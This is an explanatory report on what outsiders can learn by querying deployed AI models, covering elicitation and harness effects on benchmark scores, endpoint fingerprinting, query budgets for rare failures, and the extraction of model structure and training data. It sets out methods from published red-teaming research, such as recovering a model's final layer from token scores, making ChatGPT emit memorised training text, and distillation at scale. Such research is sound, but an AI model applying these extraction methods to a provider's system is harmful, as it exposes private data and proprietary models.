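# Probing the Capabilities of Deployed AI Models: What Queries Reveal, and Whether Providers Should Limit It

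## What is capability probing, and who does it?

Capability probing means sending an AI model many chosen queries to find out what it can and cannot do. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to them, so nearly everyone outside those companies can learn how good a model is only by asking it questions. Buyers, scientists, reporters, rivals and criminals all do this, with much the same tools. The provider, the company that runs the model, can limit what they learn. One reason to do so is to stop rivals from using the answers to train their own models.

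Suppose a firm wants a small, cheap model to check the arithmetic in its invoices, and wants to measure a candidate's accuracy before buying. Ten employees each open an account with the provider and, over a week, give the model about 130 questions per account from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. According to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced the set, the problems require nothing beyond early algebra, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one. The test portion contains 1,318 problems, according to *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025), a later paper that uses it. The employees check the answers against the key and calculate the percentage correct, which the firm uses to decide whether to buy.

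The provider sees ten accounts with no obvious connection, all sending only school mathematics questions in the same week. Someone trying to copy the model's mathematical skill would send the same kind of questions and keep the answers. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested both kinds of traffic on a monitoring system built on real chat logs. The system flagged the test runs about as often as the copying.

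If the ten employees had worked under one company account, the provider would know that they belong together. Anthropic's *API overview* lists an organisation identifier returned with every response. But this would not show what the accounts are for, since the accounts in a copying operation also belong together.

### How a question reaches a model, and what stays hidden

Most people use a deployed model through a chat window, but a firm running 1,300 questions would use the API (application programming interface), which lets a program send queries to a hosted model and receive its answers. The customer opens an account and creates a key, a secret string that the provider uses to identify who sent each request. A request can be very short. The complete example in OpenAI's beginner's guide contains little more than the name of a model, GPT-6 Astra, and an instruction to write a one-sentence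 bedtime story about a unicorn.

The provider returns a little more than the model's text. A sample reply in Anthropic's *Messages examples*, from an older version of its documentation, contains the answer ("Hello!"), the model's name, the reason the model stopped writing, and a count of tokens (12 in, 6 out). A token, often a word or part of one, is the unit of text that models read and write and that providers bill for. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token of English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. By that rule, if each school problem is 60 words long, it takes 80 tokens, and the firm's whole test takes roughly 105,000 tokens of input. The output is harder to predict because some models generate long stretches of working before the visible answer. The customer pays for this working as output, though it does not appear in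 the answer.

Anthropic's interface also keeps no memory between requests, so a program that needs a conversation has to resend all of it each time. This is convenient for testing because a tester can send each question alone, so that earlier questions don't affect later answers.

The firm has black-box access, which means it can see the model's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, name three things that such access leaves out. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns a question into an answer. Activations are the intermediate values that the model computes on the way to a particular answer. Gradients show how a result would change if the weights or the input changed slightly. An outsider with access to these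 could look for an ability directly, or retrain the model a little and see which abilities appear, instead of having to infer everything from samples of text.

Black-box users also don't usually know what the provider has added around the model. The provider may place standing instructions ahead of the user's question and may filter inputs and outputs. The firm is therefore testing the model together with these additions, and may be unable to tell which caused a poor answer. Charnock and colleagues point out that the safeguards on a commercial product can hide how capable the underlying model is, and that limits on the number of requests can leave a tester with too few answers for sound statistics.

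### Why the maker has to test it too

Providers mostly can't know in advance what their models can do, because programmers do not write a language model's abilities into it line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the model learns from examples, as an algorithm adjusts the strength of connections in a large network until the output improves, and that this produces patterns nobody coded by hand. Researchers still understand the inner workings poorly, and new capabilities sometimes appear that nobody predicted. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because, even with full access, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

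Older kinds of machine learning were easier to check. A developer who builds a system to do one job knows what sort of input it will meet, and can hold back some data with known outcomes and count how often the system gets them right. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) contrasts this procedure with the situation for general-purpose models. Nobody can list everything that people will type into a chatbot. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda for AI safety, gives the example of a system that consistently explained how to build bombs when asked in Morse code, a problem discovered only after release. It also says that current tests cannot rule out that a model has a given harmful capability.

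There is a further difficulty in the word itself. A capability, in the plain sense used in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), is something an AI system can do. But a tester never observes "can". A tester observes that the model got 1,150 of 1,300 questions right on a certain day, with a certain wording. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score (a benchmark being a fixed set of test questions) is therefore an inference about ability and not a direct measurement of it. The usual practice borrows an old model from human testing, in which an observed score φ is true ability θ plus a random error ε that averages out to zero:

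φ = θ + ε

For language models they propose something closer to

φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + ε

where s(x) is the effect of how the question is phrased, r(h) the effect of settings such as how much randomness goes into the choice of words, and g(c) the effect of the surrounding context. The extra terms matter because they are systematic. Asking more questions shrinks the random part. It does nothing about an instruction at the top of every prompt that happens to trip the model up 1,300 times in a row. Jo and Wilson do assume that the effects of phrasing cancel out over all the natural ways of putting a question, but a benchmark normally contains only one phrasing of each.

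This is why testers spend so much effort on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and repeated attempts to bring out a model's best performance. A model that fails a problem when asked for a bare number may solve it when asked to work step by step, or when given a calculator. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do applies only to one testing configuration unless it comes with an account of how the tester elicited the result. The audit cites work by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in which the method of elicitation made much more difference on certain tasks than the version of the model.

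How much elicitation is enough depends on the purpose. The invoice firm cares about ordinary performance with the prompts its own staff will write, so it has little use for a high score that took a specialist a month to reach. Someone asking whether the model could help build a weapon needs to know the most it can do, since a determined attacker will try to find that out too. Both need more than one pass through a list of questions, which means more traffic for the provider.

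### Who probes, and what they want to know

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI in daily life. Many of them probe it without calling it that. They ask it a riddle, or a question about their own village, to find out what it does well, where it fails, and whether they can trust it with their homework.

Customers with money at stake ask the same question, and providers encourage them to. OpenAI advises people comparing models to run representative tasks through them, because a model with a lower price per token can still cost more if it needs far more tokens for the same job. The firm with the invoices is roughly following this advice.

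Evaluators are people or organisations outside the provider who test a model to report on it. They include university groups, non-profits such as METR, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Some want to rank models or track progress over the years. Others look for dangerous abilities, and for them the serious mistake is a false negative, where the test misses a dangerous ability the model has. Charnock and colleagues report that leading AI companies increasingly rely on outside results when they assess risks before a release, so the provider may also read the evaluators' reports.

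Journalists want to know whether a product does what its maker claims and how it affects its users. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) describes how access can hinder this work. A chatbot's answers are not public, so a reporter has to get an account and ask it questions, and the company under investigation can restrict that account.

Competitors probe models to compare them with their own and to distill them. A laboratory about to launch a model wants to know whether it beats the others, and research papers on new methods routinely include scores for rival systems. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. A competitor writes a large number of prompts in an area such as mathematics or programming, sends them to a strong model and stores each prompt with its answer. The competitor then trains a weaker model on these pairs until its answers resemble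 the stored ones. The weaker model picks up some of the strong model's skill at a fraction of the cost of developing that skill from scratch.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as widely used and legitimate, and notes that leading laboratories distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The dispute is over unauthorised distillation, which the provider of the strong model forbids. Anthropic accuses three laboratories of copying Claude in this way through thousands of fraudulent accounts. "Distiller" here means someone who queries a model to collect answers for distillation. Model extraction is a wider term for any recovery of a model's parameters, structure or behaviour from its answers.

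People who want help causing harm also probe models, to learn whether a model is skilled enough to be worth using and which requests get past its safeguards. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Users can sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps that look harmless. Safety researchers who want to fix these weaknesses have to try the same methods.

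### Why one query does not give its sender away

A pupil, the invoice firm, a university group or a distiller might send the same question about the price of three notebooks and a pen, and the model's answer and the record in the provider's logs would be the same for each. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, 2026) starts from the observation that individual extraction queries often resemble benign ones. Anthropic gives an example close to prompts that it has seen distillers use, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and to ground its insights in real data with complete reasoning. The company says that such a prompt "may seem benign on its own", but that it identified the senders because tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

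A customer testing a model and a distiller copying it differ in what they do with the answers after receiving them. The invoice firm compares its 1,300 answers with a key and computes a percentage, while a distiller uses the same answers to train a model. The firm could even score the answers in March and train on them in June, without having planned to when it sent the queries. The volume and pattern of queries give the provider better evidence than any single query does, but honest users also send similar queries in clusters. Khilar mentions hundreds of students asking about the same problems before a homework deadline, and company scripts sending near-identical prompts from several accounts.

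### What a provider can control

A provider can try to limit what outsiders learn by controlling who may ask, how much they may ask, what the answers contain, and what they may do with the answers.

The quantity of queries is the simplest thing to limit. A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens an account may send in a given time. Anthropic caps usage per minute and spending per month, and says it does so to prevent misuse and manage capacity. The caps depend on the customer's usage tier, and customers can ask for higher caps. With a low enough cap, the invoice firm's test would have taken much longer than a week.

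Providers first control who can query their models by restricting accounts. They can require proof of identity or refuse whole regions, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters exploited those routes most. Genuine evaluators with little money would naturally use the same routes.

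A provider can limit the answer by withholding the model's reasoning, blocking some replies, or sending a suspicious query to a weaker model, which is called fallback. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards to make Claude's output less useful for illicit distillation without making the product worse for legitimate customers. If such a measure affected the invoice firm's questions, the firm would be scoring something other than the model it meant to buy, perhaps without knowing it.

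Finally, the terms of service set out what customers may do with their access and the answers they receive. They can forbid training a rival model, as well as a good deal of testing. Stanford HAI found that leading companies' terms prohibit outside research into safety and trustworthiness, and that some companies suspend researchers who report flaws.

Each of these controls acts on accounts and queries, and the provider often cannot tell who is behind them. So limits tight enough to hinder distillers and attackers will also hinder some of the customers, reporters and evaluators trying to find out what the model does.

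## What can a user learn about a model by querying it?

A customer with an ordinary account can check whether a model's answers are right, and can also find evidence in them of which model wrote them, how large one of its internal parts is, and what text it was trained on. A large enough collection of answers can be used to train another model.

### What the model can do

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do. A success shows that the model can solve the problem, while a failure may only mean that the elicitation was poor. Write S(e) for the score with set-up e, where the set-up includes the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and whatever memory the model has between steps. The best performance the model is capable of, C, then satisfies

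C ≥ max S(e), taken over every set-up e that somebody has tried.

Trying another set-up can raise the right-hand side of the inequality or leave it unchanged. No number of failures gives an upper bound, because there is always another set-up to try. The inequality assumes that the score is genuine. A model can score above its real ability if it saw the questions in training or guessed luckily on a short multiple-choice test.

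The effect can be startlingly large. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. People can solve all of them. Testing a language model on the games requires a harness, a program that shows the model each state of the game, passes its move back, and controls how much of the past it sees. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

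The lower score came from the Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI built for its own models to keep the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long histories.

These two figures also come from different settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. At the maximum setting, the Standard harness scores 62.7% and the other scores 98.6%, so the context term in Jo and Wilson's equation, g(c), accounted for about 36 points here. With reasoning effort set to none, the scores are 35.2% and 96.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the 96.7%, which is 34 points above the Standard harness's score at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also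 cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

OpenAI had explained much of this two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on puzzle games. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI gains from a higher score, but ARC Prize later made its own comparison with Astra and also found a large gap.

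Astra's 62.7% is the score to use when comparing different companies' models under equal conditions, while its 99.9% is the better measure of how much Astra can do. A misleading comparison that spread after the launch set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage did the same. When both models are scored on the Standard harness, the gap between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% is still very large.

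ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code. Astra built a small library for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted where guards would walk. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such help.

Because scores are lower bounds on a model's abilities, outsiders can find more abilities after its release. In 2023 they found that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI text model, could play chess. A more recent example is GPT-5.6 Sol, which did very badly on ARC-AGI-3. In a demonstration by the academic Ethan Mollick that OpenAI cites, the model beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2 while working inside OpenAI's Codex tool. The game came out after the model's knowledge cutoff.

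### Which model is answering

Customers often buy access to a model from a seller that did not train it. Many hosting firms run models with open weights, which anyone may download, and sell access to them. Other sellers pass requests on to closed models such as GPT-5. In both cases, a customer cannot confirm from one answer that the seller used the advertised model. A seller could send a tenth of the requests to a cheaper model and bill for the advertised one, and every answer would still look plausible.

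Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, describe a test for this that needs only the returned text and a copy of the claimed model. The auditor sends the host 200 ordinary prompts and runs each answer back through the copy. At every position the copy gives a probability for the token that actually appeared. The surprisal of that token, s, is minus the logarithm of its probability, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. Even the genuine model picks unlikely tokens now and then. The auditor therefore subtracts the surprisal to be expected at that position, H, adds up the differences over the whole answer, and divides by their expected spread:

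z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

where σ² is the variance of the surprisal at each position. If the genuine model wrote the answer, z behaves roughly like a draw from a standard normal distribution, and a value above 3 should turn up about once in 700 answers. Another model will tend to use tokens that the claimed model would hardly ever have chosen in that place, which pushes z up.

However, honest hosts choose different temperatures (how much randomness goes into picking each token), penalise repetition, or put default instructions ahead of the prompt, usually without documenting it. These choices shift z for the whole batch, whereas an occasional swap produces a few extreme answers among normal ones. So the test first finds the temperature that brings the batch's average z closest to zero, then counts the answers whose z is still above 3. To set a threshold for that count, the auditor generates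 answers from the copy in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and picks a number that at most 5% of honest batches would exceed in any of them. The thresholds were between five and eight answers in 200.

The team tried the test on 26 endpoints (addresses to which programs send requests) that served two open models and appeared to be honest. Six other models supplied the substitute answers, for a total of 143,955 responses. The test wrongly flagged at most 6.9% of honest batches at any honest endpoint. With 200 requests and 10% of the answers swapped, it caught at least 69% of dishonest batches in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and setting. In one of the other three, it caught at most 7%, even with a quarter of the answers swapped. The substitute in that case was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform with long answers.

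Mei and colleagues mixed the dishonest batches themselves, so these figures measure how well the test detects a known swap, not how often hosts cheat. The "honest" label is based on the hosts' documentation and a short check of their behaviour. The test can also flag a host for something other than a swap. One host openly added its own instructions to every prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of short-answer batches and 99% of long-answer ones, though it may have been running the model it named.

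An auditor can't run a copy of a closed model, but can record answers from the official API and compare them with the reseller's. *KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) does this with obscure factual questions. The useful questions fall between facts the model knows well and facts it doesn't know at all. The model answers them the same way each time, often with the same mistake, and other models are less likely to give that answer. In tests on 16 endpoints, the method caught all 155 substitutions that would have made commercial sense for a seller, and it raised no false alarms when the researchers checked each endpoint against itself. It flagged 7 of 28 endpoints in the field. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the reference answers exist.

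Everyday questions can also identify a model. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) asked 94 models for one-word answers to prompts such as naming a sound, a poet or a villain, and counted how often each model gave each answer. Forty new answers then identified the right model among the 94 in 92.5% of trials. Parikh applied the method to 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, and 92 matched the model they advertised. Of the other four, one was selling Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick. It identified itself as Gemma 4 when asked, and its billed token counts matched Gemma 4's. Another probably had the right model with its reasoning turned off, and two cases remain unresolved.

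A one-line question was billed as 12 input tokens with GPT-4o and 1,247 with Grok 4.7, so Grok received more than a thousand tokens of text that the customer never sees along with the question. Parikh could not read that text, or tell whether the model's developer or OpenRouter had added it.

The problem looks worse among sellers who serve regions where the official companies refuse to sell. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs. They resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini using their own credentials and don't disclose where they send the requests. In the public code behind papers from two major 2024 conferences, the study found 92 projects that used language-model APIs, 21 of which called at least one shadow API. By searching for the same addresses in other public code, it identified 17 shadow APIs and 187 papers that used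 them, 116 of which appeared in peer-reviewed conferences or journals.

They then tested three of the services on eight models each. In 11 of the 24 cases, a fingerprinting tool matched the answers to a different model from the one advertised. When the team tried the tool on endpoints whose true model they knew, it wrongly flagged correctly labeled ones 3% of the time. At that rate, fewer than one false alarm would be expected in 24 cases.

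The largest drop in accuracy, though, came where the fingerprint matched. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official API and about 37% through each of the three services, yet the tool identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know why, and they don't extend their findings to the 14 services they didn't test. The findings also don't show that the 187 papers are wrong, but the people who wrote or read those papers can't be sure which model produced the results.

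Audits that rely only on a model's text output have limits that better statistics won't remove. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ventor-QTest* that such an audit can show that an endpoint behaves differently from a trusted reference, but not which component changed or whether anyone changed it on purpose. A seller who learns to recognise the test questions can also send those to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Fang and colleagues try to make this harder with questions that look ordinary and are easy to replace.

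### How wide the model is

Providers of closed models usually keep the architecture secret. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) used a short argument from linear algebra to show that queries could reveal one part of it exactly.

At each step a language model condenses everything it has read so far into a list of d numbers, called the hidden vector. To choose the next token, it multiplies this vector, g, by a fixed matrix W that has d columns and one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a list of scores, y, one per token:

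y = W g

GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. The hidden vector is much shorter. In the open LLaMA models of 2023, its length d ranged from 4,096 to 8,192. So the model computes a long list of scores from far fewer numbers.

Suppose d = 2. Every list of scores is then a weighted sum of the two columns of W. The lists for two different prompts will normally be linearly independent, but the list for any third prompt will be a weighted sum of those two. Someone who saw only the scores could therefore conclude that d was 2. With d = 2,048, the 2,049th prompt is normally the first whose list is a weighted sum of the earlier ones.

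If the score lists for n prompts are the columns of a matrix Q, then Q = W H, where the columns of H are the n hidden vectors. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent of one another, and a product of two matrices cannot have a higher rank than either of them. Since W has only d columns, the rank of Q is at most d. It equals d once n reaches d, unless the hidden vectors or the columns of W happen to be dependent, which is very unlikely.

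Rounding errors in real scores make every column look slightly independent, so the researchers computed the singular values of Q, which measure how far the table extends in each independent direction, and looked for the point where they drop sharply. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with d = 2,048, the drop came almost exactly at 2,048. For five of six open models, the estimate was within one of the published value of d. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of the documented 768, and the model turned out to use only 757 dimensions.

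The same table also gives W, up to a scrambling. For any invertible d × d matrix G,

(W G)(G⁻¹ H) = W H

so the scores are identical whether the last layer is W or W G. What the method recovers is W G for some unknown G. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, a paper from 2026, explains how to narrow this down. The model's final normalisation step puts the hidden vectors on a sphere, and that leaves only rotations and reflections as possibilities for G.

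Commercial APIs did not return complete lists of scores, but some offered two optional features that together gave enough information to reconstruct them. One reported the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the other let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues spent a dollar or two per model to find that d was 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. Recovering all of W, up to scrambling, cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. The team also found d for two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed both values of d and asked them not to publish the values. The researchers estimated that extracting the full matrix for the cheaper version would cost under $2,000, but did not try.

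After the team reported the problem privately, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. According to the paper, these changes resemble the defences it proposes, which include banning the use of both features in the same request, removing score adjustment, and adding noise to the reported values. Such changes also limit ordinary customers, some of whom use score adjustment to control what the model writes.

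The width gives a competitor a clue to the model's total size, because the two often go together. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the recovered layer and no obvious way to recover the layers beneath it, because those layers are not linear. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) does recover a little information about deeper layers. A circle drawn on paper spans two dimensions, but one number is enough to locate a point on it. Similarly, hidden vectors may span d dimensions but lie on a curved surface of lower dimension, and the surface's dimension can reveal a narrow layer deeper in the model.

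### What was in the training data

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a large body of text, and it memorizes some passages word for word. A user who gets it to reproduce one learns something about the provider's secret training set, and perhaps about the people mentioned in it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2023) calls a passage extractable if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it verbatim.

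It is hard to tell whether a given output is memorised text or new writing. The team assembled nine terabytes of public web text and counted output as memorised only when at least 50 consecutive tokens of it appeared there. To set that threshold, they checked news articles too recent to be in the large public training sets, found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, and doubled that figure to be safe.

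ChatGPT's chat training hid memorised text without removing it. In 50 million tokens of output from gpt-3.5-turbo, only 0.02% belonged to such a match, compared with at least 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a comparable model without the chat training. The team then found a type of request that made ChatGPT continue text like an untuned model instead of acting as a chat assistant. With these requests, it output training data about 150 times as often.

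The researchers spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. The passages included paragraphs from novels, whole poems, computer code and the contact details of real people. Of the outputs the team checked for personal information, 16.9% contained some that the model had memorised.

Like a capability score, the count is a lower bound. When the team searched the web by hand for 494 sample outputs, it found 150 of them, while the nine terabytes had contained only 70. Nasr and colleagues estimate that they could extract more than ten times as much with a bigger budget. They also suggest that ChatGPT may have memorised around a gigabyte of text, but that figure is closer to a guess because it assumes that extraction would continue as it had in a much smaller open model.

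The team discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August, and gave the company 90 days to deal with it before publishing. By then they considered it safe to describe the method. The method worked on gpt-3.5-turbo but on no other commercial model they tried.

### Behaviour worth imitating

A rival who simply wants a better model can use a large set of good answers to improve it, but has little use for these details, such as the width of a hidden vector. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, describes imitating a closed model's behaviour as the aim of a family of attacks. Carlini and colleagues distinguish two standards for such a copy. A high-accuracy copy performs as well as the original on some chosen kind of task, while a high-fidelity copy gives the same output for every input. A distiller usually needs only high accuracy on the tasks the product is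 for.

Someone who wants to distill a model, which means training another model on its answers, first has to know which of its skills are worth copying. They can find this out with an ordinary capability test. The scores also help them decide which answers to keep, because a strong model's wrong answers make poor training examples.

A model's answers often show how it does a task. ARC Prize examined Astra's notes from the games and found that the model had invented a compact notation for tracking objects, rules and plans, with entries for the player's position, direction and next moves. ARC Prize published samples because they help explain the high scores. A competitor could in principle use notes like these to teach another model to track a game in the same way. But even ARC Prize could not see Astra's private reasoning.

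A copy of a model can seem closer to the original than it is. Fingerprinting suggested that one of the shadow APIs was serving Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in place of GPT-4o-mini. When Zhang and colleagues tested the two models side by side, Qwen scored nearly as well on a set of graduate-level science questions (42.9% against 44.6%) but much worse on competition mathematics (3.3% against 14.4%). The study doesn't show that either model was distilled from the other, but a distiller who tested a copy only on the science questions could overestimate it in the same way.

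Evaluators can also look for resemblances that suggest one model derives from another. Parikh compared the one-word answers of Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, with those of the rest of the panel. Its closest match by a wide margin was Qwen3 235B, an open model whose own closest match was Palmyra X5. This similarity doesn't prove that Writer built one from the other, and hidden instructions added to Palmyra's prompts may also affect its answers.

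*Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) treats such imitation as a threat that comes with selling any black-box access. The other things that queries reveal also largely follow from selling access. Users also look for weaknesses in a model's safeguards, either to report them as evaluators or to exploit them as attackers.

| What queries reveal | Use to an evaluator | Use to an attacker |
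|---|---|---|
| Capability | Show that a model has a dangerous ability; compare models and follow progress | Pick a model good enough for a planned misuse; find skills worth copying |
| Identity | Confirm that results belong to the model named; expose sellers who swap models | Learn which model runs behind a product and apply weaknesses already known in it |
| Structure | Estimate the size of a model whose provider keeps it secret | Learn about a rival's design; prepare other attacks |
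| Training data | Find private or copyrighted text, or test questions, that the model has memorised | Recover personal details and other secrets |
| Behaviour worth imitating | Study how a model solves problems; look for signs that it derives from another | Collect answers to train a competing model |

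## How many queries does it take?

The number of queries depends on what the sender wants to find out. Parikh identified each model from forty one-word answers. Showing that a model rarely fails takes tens of thousands of queries, and a broad public evaluation can take hundreds of thousands per model. Nobody can calculate in advance how many answers it takes to copy a skill, but one team greatly improved a model by training it on only 1,000 answers.

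### Ruling out a rare failure

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model gives dangerous advice when people ask it about cleaning products. She sends n such requests, and every answer is safe. If the model failed at a rate p, the chance of n safe answers in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

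p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To exclude a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 answers with no failures. If one answer is dangerous, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and she needs about 47,000 answers to exclude the same rate.

Sending 30,000 queries takes 10 hours at a rate limit of 50 requests a minute, and 60 days at a limit of 500 a day. The model may change during those 60 days. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that some providers replace the weights behind an API address without notice.

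The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the requests people will send. If the evaluator sends ten questions 3,000 times each, she learns a lot about those ten but little about any others. A rate of 1 in 10,000 may also be too high for a popular product. If a million people a day ask about cleaning products, a model that fails at just under that rate will give dangerous advice to nearly 100 of them.

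### Repeated attempts

An attacker may need only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A request that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. Evaluators measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a question succeeds, averaged over the questions. This measure suits tasks such as programming, where a user can run every attempt and keep the one that works.

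A tester can't work out pass@k from the average score on single attempts. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every problem. Both score 50% on single attempts. With ten attempts per problem the first still scores 50%, and the second scores 99.9%. The tester therefore has to repeat every question. The usual method is to collect n attempts, with n at least k, count the c successes, and calculate the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n would include one:

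pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Measuring pass@100 on 1,000 questions takes at least 100,000 queries.

Even a short test requires many queries when each question needs many attempts. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) put 120 questions to each of 20 models, 80 times per question. That made 9,600 queries per model and 192,000 in all, averaging 15,434 tokens each. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) reports the same volume. The researchers ran the models on their own hardware, so no provider's rate limit applied.

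### Forecasting rare behaviour

An evaluator who can't send enough queries to see a rare failure might be able to predict it from a smaller test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Anthropic, starts from the fact that a request a model nearly always refuses may still occasionally work. The paper calls the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability, p. Measuring p for each query gives more information than recording whether a single answer was bad.

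The highest p in a test rises with the number of queries, and the team found that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by roughly the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have a p of at least 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶) and the top 0.1% have a p of at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). In base 10, −log p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to about 2.7 and then 1.8, so the worst of 100,000 queries should work about once in 60 attempts. In practice, the team fits a line to the ten highest values in the test and extends it.

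They tried this on Claude models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. Across all the settings, the method underestimated the worst query's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

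The forecasts depend heavily on the ten highest values, which vary from one test set to another. They also assume that future queries will resemble the tested ones, but a real attacker will adapt.

This helps outsiders less than it helps the provider. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated p from the model's token probabilities, which takes one pass per query. Someone who sees only text has to estimate p by sending the same query repeatedly. When the team did this, they collected 100 answers per query, and 500 where successes were scarce. At 100 answers each, a test of 1,000 queries needs 100,000 answers. The team suggests stopping early on queries that look unlikely to be among the worst, which would reduce the number of answers needed.

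*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a version of the model steered towards the harmful behaviour, then corrects for the steering. The correction requires the probability that the original model would have produced each answer, so this method also favours people with more than black-box access.

### Comparing two models

To find out which of two models is better, an evaluator needs enough questions to separate a real difference from luck. A formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the number. In a slightly condensed form it is

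n = (z₁ + z₂)² V / δ²

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a question. The z terms set how sure the evaluator wants to be. Conventional choices are a 5% chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist (z₁ = 1.96) and an 80% chance of detecting one that does (z₂ = 0.84). The second figure is called the power of the test. These choices make (z₁ + z₂)² about 7.85.

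If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, a model that gets 70% right has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Two such models given different questions have V = 0.42. To detect a difference of two percentage points, the evaluator needs

n = 7.85 × 0.42 / 0.02² ≈ 8,240

questions for each model, or about 16,500 queries in total.

Giving both models the same questions lowers the number. With separate sets, one model may get harder questions by chance, and the evaluator can't tell this apart from lower ability. With one set, both models face the same hard questions, so this piece of luck cancels out. In the formula, V becomes

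V = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

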